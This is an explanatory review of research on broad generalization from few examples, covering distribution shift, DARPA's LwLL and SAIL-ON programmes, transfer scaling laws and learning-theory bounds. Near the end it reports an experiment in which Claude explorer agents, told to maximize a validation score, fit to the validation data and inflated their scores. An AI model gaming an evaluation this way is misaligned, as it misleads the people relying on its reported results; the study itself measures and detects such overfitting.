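# Broad Generalization from Few Additional Examples: Research Approaches and the Evidence for Progress

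## What the goal means and which approaches are proposed

Broad generalization from few additional examples is a goal of research in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. A system that achieved it would need only a few more examples, whatever training it had already had, to perform well on many new tasks and in environments unlike those it was trained in. Researchers, a handful of new companies and the United States government have taken up this goal, but not all of them define it the same way.

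Suppose a team wants to train a model to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue. The team collects images from four hospitals, pathologists label each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The team then measures accuracy on test data, which are images kept out of training. If those images come from the same four hospitals, a high score mainly shows that the model works on new images similar to the ones it was trained on. A fifth hospital then installs the model. The hospital's laboratory stains tissue a little differently, its scanner renders colours differently, and accuracy falls. A pathologist there uses a spare hour to label 20 images.

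The difference between the four hospitals and the fifth is a distribution shift, which means that the data or environments a learner encounters after training differ from those it was trained on. Prior data is everything the learner was trained on before it was given data from the fifth hospital, including the images from the four hospitals and, if the team started from a model already trained on web photographs, those photographs too. The 20 labelled images are the additional examples, and their number is written *k*, so here *k* = 20. Adaptation is any change they cause in the classifier's behaviour. The team might use fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the weights on the labelled images. If the model accepts several images at once, the team might instead use in-context learning, which means placing the labelled images in the input beside the image to be classified and leaving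 the weights unchanged.

Broad generalization would mean that the same procedure worked at the fifth hospital, at the sixtieth, on X-rays, and on tasks that nobody had in mind when building the classifier. Success at the fifth hospital alone would be one case of adaptation.

### Three goals that are easy to confuse

In the strictest case, the classifier must work at the fifth hospital before anyone there has labelled any examples, so *k* = 0. Researchers usually call this out-of-distribution generalization, which *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes as applying a model to data from a different distribution than its training data.

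Adapting with few examples is a different goal. The classifier may fail on the first morning, as long as 20 images are enough to correct it. The aim is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The developers may use as much prior data as they can get.

A third goal is to reach the same competence with less prior data. A natural measure of progress is the data multiplier, or how many times as much data a baseline method needs to reach the same performance. If the baseline needs 100,000 images to reach some accuracy and a new method needs 10,000, the multiplier is 10.

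Progress on one of these goals doesn't necessarily bring progress on the others. A model trained on most of the public web may adapt from 20 images and still use data very inefficiently overall. A method with a multiplier of 10 may fail at the fifth hospital just as the baseline does, because it has learned the same dependence on the original four hospitals' colours from a tenth of the images. The goals can also conflict, since an easy way to make a model adapt quickly is to train it on far more data beforehand.

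### Degrees of generalization

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gave the phrase "broad generalization" much of its current meaning. It defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes degrees of it.

Chollet's lowest level is a system that does not generalize at all, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation and so faces no uncertainty. Local generalization means handling new cases from a known distribution after seeing plenty of examples, as when a classifier trained on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks and environments "without further human intervention", including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar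 kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019, Chollet found it only in humans and possibly in other intelligent species. He also thought that, arguably, no AI system of the time had reached the broad level.

Whether a success counts as generalization depends on whose earlier experience is considered. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, to situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, to situations new to both the system and the people who built it. In the hospital example, suppose an engineer knows that the fifth hospital's stain tends to be pink and writes a colour-correction step before training begins. The classifier was not trained on any pink images, so its success at that hospital is system-centric generalization, but it is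 not developer-aware generalization because the engineer solved that part of the problem in advance.

Broad generalization therefore requires more than performing well on many tasks. Chollet points out that collections of language tests such as GLUE and SuperGLUE contain varied tasks, but developers know them beforehand and can practise for them. More generally, he argues that developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can make a system skilled at a task while hiding how well it generalizes. His formal measure of intelligence, which scores how efficiently a system acquires skills, is intended to correct for this. From here on, broad generalization means good performance over a wide range of tasks and environments that neither the learner nor its developers prepared for individually. The system may be given *k* examples of a new task, but it may not be redesigned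 for each one.

The condition is hard to check. In his essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), the roboticist Eric Jang gives the example of the image generator DALL-E, which drew a banana performing stand-up comedy when asked for one. He says that the training data contain no such pictures, but qualifies this with "I think" in brackets. When the prior data are a web-sized collection, it is hard for an outsider to be more certain than that.

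The same doubt applies to any success with few examples. If a large pretrained model classifies the fifth hospital's images well after seeing 20 of them, it may have learned from the 20. But its prior data may also have included many images with similar stains, in which case the shift was smaller than it looked. The prior data may even have included the test images or near copies of them, which is called contamination. Or the model could already recognize tumours and only learned from the 20 images which of two words to answer with. How well the model would do at new hospitals depends on which explanation is right, and much of the difficulty in judging progress is telling them apart.

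### Kinds of distribution shift

Here *x* is an input (an image) and *y* is its correct label (tumour or no tumour). P(*x*) is the distribution of the images a learner receives, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each label given an image.

- In a shift of the inputs, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays put: a new scanner makes every image bluer, and pathologists would still label each piece of tissue as before.
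- In a shift of the relation between inputs and labels, P(*y* | *x*) changes: the fifth hospital's pathologists count a borderline growth as a tumour where the other four call it benign.
- In a shift of the task, the question changes: the fifth hospital wants to know which of six types of tumour an image shows, and the prior data contain no such labels.

Real cases mix these. If the fifth hospital is a referral centre that sees mostly cancer patients, tumours there may look the same as they do elsewhere, but they are more common, so both P(*x*) and P(*y* | *x*) change.

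Whether a learner can succeed with no new examples (*k* = 0) depends on the kind of shift. If a new scanner makes the images bluer, the old rule is still correct. A classifier that learned that rule and does not rely on colour needs no new labels, so failure at *k* = 0 is a defect in the learner. If the pathologists' convention changes, the same image has a different correct label, and no number of images from the first four hospitals can reveal it. The learner needs some information about the new hospital, whether labelled examples, a written description, or a feature of the images that it has learned to associate with the other convention. A new task likewise has to be specified. Without such information, failure at *k* = 0 is unavoidable.

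Ilievski and colleagues point out that the standard framework for mathematical guarantees, "probably approximately correct" learning, concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data, and that theory for extending a model or transferring it to another domain is less well established.

### The proposed approaches

The simplest proposal is more varied prior data. If a model trains on data from four hundred hospitals instead of four, the fifth hospital's stain will probably resemble one it has seen. Jang argues that large, diverse datasets do more for generalization than clever assumptions built into the model. To get a system that performs some task *g\**, he proposes training it on many related tasks, with a description of the task as part of each input, and then supplying the description of *g\** at test time. Similarly, in robotics, a controller can be trained in many differently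 configured simulators, so that in the real world it only has to infer which kind of world it is in. Broadening the prior data also makes it harder to say that a later test was new.

Meta-learning trains a system to learn from a few examples. Each training item is a small task τ with a set S_τ of *k* examples and a set Q_τ of test cases. The system adapts to the examples and then answers the test cases. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average, over tasks, of L(A(θ, S_τ), Q_τ), where A(θ, S_τ) is the adapted learner and L is its error on the test cases. Jang describes a related method from his own work, in which he and colleagues trained a network to predict improved behaviour from a video of a weaker system's attempts. Meta-learning relies on the assumption that the new task will resemble the training tasks, at least in how one learns it.

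Other researchers would build in the missing knowledge by hand. If a system searches only among short programs assembled from sensible parts, three examples may be enough to single out the right one. Banerjee and Bober-Irizar (2024) applied this approach to ARC, Chollet's collection of puzzles in which a solver sees three to five pairs of coloured grids and must work out the transformation between them. They adapted MIT's DreamCoder and gave it a programming language of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling it in. A neural network trained on problems that DreamCoder generated predicts which operations to try next for each puzzle, reducing a search that would otherwise grow exponentially. In one solved puzzle, the program defined a function that sets a background to orange, applied it to each object separately, and put the results back in their original positions.

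DreamCoder composed that solution itself, but people chose the operations with such puzzles in mind, so they deserve some of the credit under Chollet's developer-aware notion of generalization. Ilievski and colleagues also note that current systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols sometimes have lower reported accuracy and scale less well.

Methods based on invariance use differences between training environments to detect unreliable features. If a blue tint accompanies tumours in one hospital but not in the other three, the tint is probably an accident of that hospital, and the training procedure should penalize reliance on it. The model should then rely on features whose relation to the label holds everywhere, ideally because they reflect what a tumour is. This hope rests on a contrast that Ilievski and colleagues draw between human learners, who reason about causes, and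 statistical ones, which follow correlations. They also say that finding high-level causal variables in raw observations remains a significant challenge. These methods also need training hospitals that differ in the respect that will matter later. If all four hospitals use identical scanners, comparing them can't show which features depend on the scanner.

Another approach is to expect the trained model to make errors in the new environment and correct it there. Such test-time adaptation includes in-context learning, fine-tuning on the *k* examples, and methods that use only unlabelled images from the fifth hospital, for instance to recalibrate the model to the new range of colours. In test-time training, the system temporarily updates its weights using the examples that come with a test problem.

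Finally, some groups want to change the model's architecture (the layout of the network) or its training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve). The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports on two such companies. Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that nearly all current systems use to adjust their weights in small steps. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience.

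Researchers can combine these approaches freely, but they disagree about where a learner's useful assumptions should come from. Jang would get them from data, while the designers of program-search systems specify many of them directly. In April 2024, Banerjee and Bober-Irizar thought that hybrid systems like DreamCoder and very large models could both make progress, and left open which would do better. They also said that no solution based on machine learning solved a significant portion of ARC, which is no longer true.

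### Who has made it a research goal

The aim has a modest place in United States federal policy. The White House's budget director, Russell Vought, and its director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, sent agency heads research priorities for fiscal year 2027 on 23 September 2025 (date from Federal Budget IQ's *What's Next*). Their memorandum (White House, 2025) lists "data-efficient and high-performance AI techniques and systems" among the areas to emphasize in fundamental AI research, along with new architectures, interpretability and robustness. The stated reason is continued American leadership in the field. Vought and Kratsios also ask for better ways to measure reliability, accuracy and robustness.

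The phrase covers the third goal above, needing less data, and perhaps also adaptation. The memorandum does not define the phrase or set a numerical target for it, whereas DARPA, the US defence research agency, has set such targets for its own programmes. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, note that the memorandum will not directly influence federal spending.

Private investors have been less tentative. Aidan Smith and the brothers Asher and Ben Spector founded Flapping Airplanes in San Francisco in late 2025. Its stated purpose is data efficiency, and it raised $180 million in January 2026. According to The Decoder, the company aims to build systems that learn more like humans, who it estimates are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping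 Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Sequoia Capital, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that data, not computing power, now limits progress, because there is only one internet and AI developers have used it up. The founders give a commercial reason, summarized in Blasting News' *Flapping Airplanes* (2026): a model that needs less data would be usable in science, robotics and specialized business tasks, where data are scarce. The same article mentions the hope that such models would also generalize better and cost less to adapt to new fields, and it reports that the founders admit their ideas may fail. Asher Spector makes the boldest claim, quoted in UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, that a model a million times more efficient with data would be about a million times easier to deploy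 in the economy.

That remark conflates two of the goals, on the assumption that whatever lets a model learn language from less text will also let it learn a particular firm's paperwork from fewer documents. This may be right, since a better learning rule could help at both stages, but it could be wrong if the saving comes from assumptions about language that don't help with paperwork. To test it, an experiment would have to measure both how much text and how many of the firm's documents the same model needs.

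Press accounts of the October round contain no such measurement. Neither Stanciuc nor UA.News reports a data multiplier, a benchmark score or a comparison with a baseline method. The company had no product on sale, and the technical work its founders described was software for graphics chips. They say this "megakernel" framework can train a model, run it and play video games within a single application, so that the chip spends less time idle. Such software makes each training run cheaper but does not reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The valuation is therefore evidence of investors' expectations, but not yet of how the company's models learn.

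## How progress is measured

A company that says its models learn from less data could support the claim with an adaptation curve, which plots performance on test cases against *k*, the number of additional examples. For the tumour classifier at the fifth hospital, the team would measure accuracy with no labelled images from that hospital, then with 5, 10, 20 and 50. It would repeat each measurement with different random choices of images, because a lucky set of ten can do better than an unlucky set of twenty.

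Researchers often report accuracy at only one number of examples, which can mislead. Suppose two learners sort tumours into six types. Learner A is right 70% of the time with no examples and 74% of the time after ten. Learner B starts at 40% and also reaches 74%. B gained 34 points from the examples and A only 4, because A could already do most of the task. A hospital that only wants a working classifier may not care, but the difference matters for predicting how each learner would do on a task where A's prior data don't help.

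The size of the gain can also mislead. Errors usually become harder to remove as fewer remain, so A's 4-point gain may have been harder to achieve than 4 points of B's gain. B may also have started low only because its answers were not in the expected form. Experiments that train on random rewards can reveal gains that come from correcting the form.

Haugh, Langley and Shapiro (2021), in *Rapid Learning in Machines*, a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommend reporting the whole learning curve, which shows where a learner starts, how fast it improves and where it levels off. If one method improves faster at first but levels off lower, the two curves can cross, so which method appears better can depend on *k*, the number of examples. Haugh and colleagues also object to the terms "one-shot" and "few-shot" learning because they suggest that learning is complete after one or a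 few examples. A program that only stores examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one learns something from its first example, but usually needs more. The shape of the curve also depends on the task. If a category contains several quite different subtypes, for example, a learner needs at least one example of each.

### Constant savings and better exponents

Comparing two curves at the same number of examples gives a difference in performance, while comparing them at the same performance gives the data multiplier. The two comparisons can leave very different impressions of the same result.

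Suppose a baseline trained on *n* examples has error n^(−0.25), so it needs e^(−4) examples to reach a target error *e*. One new method halves the error to 0.5 × n^(−0.25) at every *n*, so it needs (0.5/e)^4 examples, a sixteenth of the baseline's number whatever the target. A second method has error n^(−0.5) and needs e^(−2) examples. The baseline needs e^(−4)/e^(−2) = e^(−2) times as many, a multiplier that grows as the target becomes stricter.

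| Method | Examples for error 0.1 | Multiplier | Examples for error 0.01 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, n^(−0.25) | 10,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 | 1 |
| Half the error at every *n* | 625 | 16 | 6,250,000 | 16 |
| Better exponent, n^(−0.5) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first method saves the same factor at every scale. The second has a better exponent, so a multiplier measured in a small experiment would understate its saving at larger scales. A multiplier therefore means little without the level of performance at which it was measured. This applies both to Flapping Airplanes' estimate of people's advantage over current models and to the multipliers measured for language models.

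Real curves rarely differ only in the exponent. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) compares two ways of dividing training among kinds of medical scan, and fits the loss (a measure of error) on each kind to C/T^β, where T is the amount of training computation. For abdominal CT scans, the method that accounts for transfer between kinds of scan has a better exponent than dividing the training in proportion to the data (0.407 against 0.302), but it also has a larger constant C (5.02 against 2.05). On these fits, it has the higher loss until T ≈ 5,000, in the study's units, and the lower loss after that. Because the horizontal axis is computation, the method's advantage is a saving in computation, which need not mean that the model requires fewer scans.

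### How much data pretraining is worth

A data multiplier can also express what a model brings with it. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models saw only Python. Others first trained on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, before fine-tuning on Python. The "effective data transferred", D_T, is the additional Python that a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would have needed to match the pretrained model's loss. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

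D_T = c · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of the model's parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and position), and *c*, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For pretraining on text, *c* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the researchers read from their graph that D_T was about 1,000 times D_F. The formula gives about 470 times, so its estimate for any single case is rough.

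The multiplier is (D_F + D_T)/D_F, which is approximately c · N^β/(D_F)^(1−α) when D_T is much larger than D_F. It falls as the amount of fine-tuning data, D_F, grows. With α = 0.18, using ten times as much Python data divides the multiplier by about 6.6.

The formula compares models of equal size at equal loss and does not count pretraining, which used 24 billion characters of text. It holds only when the fine-tuning data are at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to get within about 1% of its best achievable loss. When Python data were plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They tested only transformers (the usual architecture of language models), with Python as the only target, and did not tune the training settings for small datasets.

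They also extrapolated the formula to very few examples. By this estimate, a text-trained model the size of GPT-3 would start with the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. They call this speculative because it extends the fit by five orders of magnitude in data and two in model size, and treats examples in the input as equivalent to fine-tuning.

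*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead gives the loss directly, as (G + A·p^(−α))·f^(−β) + E, where *p* is the amount of pretraining data plus one, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Equating the losses of models with and without pretraining gives a multiplier of [(G + A)/(G + A·p^(−α))]^(1/β). This multiplier does not depend on *f*, whereas in the formula of Hernandez and colleagues it shrinks as fine-tuning data grow. The choice of formula therefore affects forecasts of the multiplier for larger fine-tuning datasets.

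### What a generalization claim must state

A multiplier measured on the shift from text to Python may not carry over to other shifts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a taxonomy, known as GenBench after the project's website, for describing generalisation experiments. Its five headings were designed for language processing but also work as a checklist for the tumour classifier.

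- Motivation: the hospital's is practical, since it needs to know where the classifier will work. Other researchers want to know whether a model generalizes as people do, whether it learned the intended task, or whether it serves different groups of people fairly.
- Type of generalization: the fifth hospital is a new domain. A test may instead concern new tasks, new languages, new combinations of familiar parts, grammatical structure, or robustness to accidental patterns in the training data.
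- Type of shift: P(*x*) may change, or P(*y* | *x*), or both. A fourth entry, "assumed", covers studies that suppose there is a shift without checking.
- Source of the shift: the data may differ naturally, as between hospitals, or an experimenter may split one natural collection, generate one side of the comparison, or generate everything. Generated data give the experimenter more control.
- Location of the shift: it may lie between pretraining and fine-tuning, between training and test, or in several places at once. If the team fine-tunes on 20 images from the fifth hospital and tests on others from there, only the first of these shifts is present. Testing at a sixth hospital adds the second.

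The wording of a task can change the type of shift. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The same input therefore has different correct labels in the two kinds of review. If the input also names the product, the labels no longer conflict, and a learner that has seen both kinds of review may face no shift.

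Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments. Most had practical motives, and only 3% concerned fairness. They found that studies of in-context learning rarely examine how the test data relate to the training data, so the shift is often only assumed. They also provide an evaluation card for classifying experiments under the five headings. The card does not record *k*, the baseline or the computing budget, so a claim about learning from few examples also needs an adaptation curve.

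### Two programmes with written targets

DARPA wrote such requirements into two research programmes. The first, Learning with Less Labeling, began with a solicitation for proposals, DARPA's *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* (2018). The solicitation stated that deep neural networks usually need one billion to ten billion labelled examples, and sought a million-fold cut in the labels needed to build a model. It also sought to adapt models to new environments with hundreds of labels or fewer.

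The solicitation fixed a level of performance for each task and lowered the number of labels over two phases of 18 months each. The first three tasks use mean average precision and the last uses BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones. Both are standard measures in their fields.

| Task | Required score | Labels to build a model (phase 1 → phase 2) | Labels to adapt (phase 1 → phase 2) |
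|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in images | 80% | 100,000 → 100 | 1,000 → 100 |
| Classifying objects | 97% | 1,000,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 100 |
| Recognizing activities in video | 41% | phase 2 only: 1,000 | phase 2 only: 100 |
| Machine translation | 47% | phase 2 only: 1,000 | phase 2 only: 100 |

Each system had to work without human help. It could use unlimited unlabelled data, draw on existing public datasets and models, and request labels for particular examples through a software interface. DARPA would decide before each test which datasets were allowed. That rule kept a team from winning simply by finding more labelled data, but the targets still measured savings in labels, which are only one part of the data.

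The million-fold figure also depends on the baseline. A requirement of 1,000 labels is a million-fold cut from a billion but a thousandfold cut from a million. In DARPA's *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines* (2018), the programme's manager, Wade Shen, gave the example of cutting a system's training images from a million to one, but the lowest target in the solicitation was 100 labels. The programme page, DARPA's *LwLL*, marks the work as complete but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether any team met the targets.

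The second programme, SAIL-ON, tested whether systems could cope with changes their developers had not foreseen. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator gave the example of chess rules that change in the middle of a game. A system should recognize that the world has changed, work out how, adapt its response, and update its model of the world.

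DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) criticized earlier research in which the people developing a solution also invented the novelty. The programme therefore had some teams write software that generated novelties, others build agents (systems that act in an environment), and a government team check the results independently. DARPA planned to test each agent in several domains. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the participants sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects to changed rules, goals and events, each with easy, medium and hard versions.

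*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that was evaluated on the board game Monopoly, in trials of 100 games against three simple opponents. In one game of each trial, independent evaluators introduced a change, such as a different rent or order of properties, and kept it for the remaining games. The agent's developers did not know the set of possible changes.

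Before any change, the agent won 76% of its Monopoly games and the next best team's agent won 64%. After changes to the positions and colour groups of properties, it won between 75% and 82%, although it correctly detected the change in only 32% to 52% of trials. It may have kept winning more because of its design than because it learned. The agent values each position with a formula that uses rents, ownership and other features of the current board, and its developers used few fixed constants so that the formula would still work when the game changed. Although it was the better agent at ordinary Monopoly, it won only 29% after hard versions of another kind of change, such as new classes of property or action, while the best competing agent won 43%.

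The programme's scoring made these explanations hard to separate. "Novelty reaction performance" divided an agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it, so an agent that was better at Monopoly could score higher without adapting at all. Some changes also seem to have made the game easier, since the agent won 94% of its games after one group of medium-difficulty changes to attributes such as rents and mortgage rates. Running the same agent on the altered games with its updating switched off would have shown how much adaptation contributed. Plotting wins against the number of games since the change would have given an adaptation curve, with each game as an additional example.

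Later measures came closer to this. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists the average number of instances an agent needs to detect a novelty and its asymptotic performance, the level it eventually reaches. Its test scenario gave half marks to an agent that recognized a novelty but abandoned the mission because it could not understand the change well enough to continue. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a higher standard in *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*: a system should get better at handling changes as it meets more of them. Trials with one change each, like those in the Monopoly evaluation, cannot test for that.

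DARPA's programme page, *SAIL-ON*, marks this work as complete too and gives no overall results. According to an award abstract on Inknowvation, a website that lists research awards, an agent from the contractor SIFT met the programme's targets for detection and adaptation in three domains. The abstract appears to be the contractor's own account and gives no scores.

### Controls

Five controls help separate generalization from other explanations of a good score: disclosing prior data, checking for contamination, comparing against a baseline with equal compute, having an outsider choose the distribution shifts, and testing on several unrelated shifts.

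If developers don't disclose a model's prior data, outsiders cannot tell whether a test involved a shift. Hupkes and colleagues cite BIG-bench, a collection of language tests, several of which are meant to measure generalization. The models tested on it had undisclosed training data, so researchers could only assume there was a shift. Developers also need to disclose what they built in by hand, such as a colour correction for the fifth hospital's stain.

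Hernandez and colleagues ran a test similar to a contamination check because they worried that their pretraining text contained some Python. Without fine-tuning, their larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers then added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the original result had come from the same amount of stray Python, the equivalent amount of Python-only training should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, and they concluded that most of the effect was transfer from text. The experiment makes a leak of 0.3% unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Each added character was worth about 3.5 characters of Python-only training, so if stray Python was worth as much, less than 0.1% of the text could have produced the original result.

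The baseline should get as much compute and tuning effort as the new method. A method may appear to need less data only because its developers trained it for longer on the same examples. If the new method starts from a pretrained model, the comparison should either count the resources used in pretraining or start the baseline from the same model. Both methods should also run in the same harness, since the software around a model can change its score.

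Someone other than the developer should choose the shifts and keep them hidden until the test. Developers who choose their own may favour shifts that suit their method, even without meaning to. Hiding the shifts becomes less effective when a team can retake the test, because it can begin to use its scores to fit its system to the test.

Finally, the test needs several unrelated shifts. Testing on five new scanners repeats nearly the same shift five times, and a classifier that ignores colour might pass every time. A new scanner, a new labelling convention and a different organ would test different abilities. Researchers should report the results separately, because an average can hide a failure. The Monopoly agent, for example, won more games than its best competitor under eight of the nine kinds of change, but far fewer under the ninth. For data from different groups of people, Hupkes and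 colleagues mention a stricter summary, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

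## What theory says can be learned from few examples

An adaptation curve measures how well a learner did on the tasks it was tested on. Theorems can give guarantees about untested cases, but only under assumptions, and a counting argument shows why those assumptions are necessary.

Suppose the fifth hospital has 60 images. A pathologist labels 50, and the classifier must label the other 10. Each image either shows a tumour or does not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label the 10, all consistent with the 50 known labels. Whatever the classifier answers for an image, it is right in half of these labellings, so averaged over all 1,024 it labels five images correctly. A classifier that guesses at random has the same average, as does one that always gives the opposite of its best judgement. This is the no-free-lunch argument. Labelling more images first does not help, because any ten left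 unlabelled would still have 1,024 possible labellings.

The argument gives every labelling equal weight, which is unrealistic for tissue images because images that look alike usually have the same label. But the labels collected so far cannot prove that this pattern holds for the unlabelled images, so it remains an assumption. A learner that needs few examples must therefore be biased towards some labellings before it sees any examples. This bias may come from an engineer or from prior data, and it helps only when it suits the task.

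### Short rules

A learner can benefit from preferring rules with short descriptions. Before looking at any labels, the team lists 1,024 candidate rules, so 10 bits are enough to name any one of them. The learner then picks a listed rule that fits all *n* examples.

A rule whose true error is above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits *n* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If the list contains 2^b rules, the chance that any such bad rule fits all the examples is at most 2^b · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

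error ≤ (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

With 50 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 10-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most (6.93 + 3.00)/50, or about 0.20. For a 100-bit rule, the formula gives 1.45, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. The 100-bit rule may still be accurate, but with 2^100 candidates, the calculation can't rule out that a bad one fits 50 examples by luck. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.20 for the 100-bit rule would take 362 examples.

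The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in, so the language must be fixed before anyone sees the labels. The rule "crowded dark nuclei mean a tumour" might take ten bits in a language that has words for nuclei and crowding, but thousands of bits in a language of pixel values. Pretraining can supply such words from prior data, which is one legitimate way for it to reduce the number of additional examples a learner needs.

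Contamination breaks the guarantee at the same point. If the prior data contained the 50 labelled images, the language could include a short word meaning "the labels of these 50 images". A rule using that word would be short and fit the 50 images perfectly, but could be useless on any other image.

### A test with research agents

Most learners make some errors even on the examples they have seen, and the bound for them has a square root. If a procedure chooses among M descriptions fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ its measured error on *n* examples differs from its true error by at most √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)), whichever description it chooses. For 10-bit descriptions (M = 1,024), 50 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.33.

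*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this form to study why machine-learning benchmarks remain useful after years of reuse. Reuse should let researchers fit their methods to the tests, but studies with fresh test data have found that most of the improvements are real. Bertran and colleagues suspected that this is because successful methods have short descriptions.

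They tested this with AI agents, all instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus, on eight datasets that included census records, photographs and text. An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed a training program and received a score on validation data (data reserved for comparing models). Another agent summarized the resulting strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh "reproducer" agent received the summary and the training data, but not the explorer's code or the validation data.

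The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's best score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved that score. Reproducers given no summary only matched the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices. The reproducer's performance held up with a 16-token summary but collapsed with an 8-token one, which left out the batch size and two other settings.

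For a 32-token description, the formula still gives a margin of about 20 percentage points, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens while the agents write in a narrow technical shorthand.

Restricting what the explorer could learn from the validation data gave tighter guarantees. After each attempt, the explorer received one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement, and the margin with 5,000 examples is 4.7 points. A sharper version of the formula, for classification, gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points. On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with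 full scores.

The hypothesis also predicts when reproduction should fail. In another experiment, the explorers could read the individual validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries did not match the inflated score at any of the 38. They also failed to match the validation score at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which were false alarms.

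Every reproducer had a training set of at least 20,000 examples, so none of these agents learned from few examples. But the experiment still shows how much the length of a description depends on its reader. Sixteen tokens were enough only because the reproducer could already interpret the names of the optimizers and network designs. If Claude had also memorized validation data during pretraining, information would have reached the reproducer outside the summary, and the guarantee would not apply. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely because explorers improved gradually and very short summaries failed, but they say testing on datasets collected after the model's training would be a more direct check.

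### When the new data differ

The bounds so far assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. In the hospital case, they apply to images from the fifth hospital if the labelled examples are a random sample of its images, but they don't guarantee how well a rule learned at the other four will work there. Theorists call the setting with plentiful labels the source and the new one the target.

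Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known bound for this situation. For any rule *h* in a class H of candidate rules,

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The team can estimate the source error from labelled source images. The second term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the source and target images differ in ways that matter to the rules in H. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. If those shares are 5% and 45%, the difference is 0.40. The second term is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules, and the team can estimate it using only unlabelled images from both places.

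The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors for any single rule in H, and *h*\* is the rule that achieves it. The bound holds because whenever *h* is wrong about a target image, either *h*\* is also wrong about it or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error, plus ½ d(S, T), plus the source and target errors of *h*\*, which sum to λ.

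The team can't estimate λ without target labels. Suppose the borderline growths that the first four hospitals call benign make up 30% of the images at every hospital. The fifth hospital might also call them benign, or it might call them tumours. The labelled source images and unlabelled target images are the same in both cases, and ½ d(S, T) is zero. A classifier that is perfect on the source has a target error of 0 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. λ is 0 in the first case if H contains the correct rule, and at least 0.30 in the second, because any answer about a borderline growth is wrong either at the first four hospitals or at the fifth.

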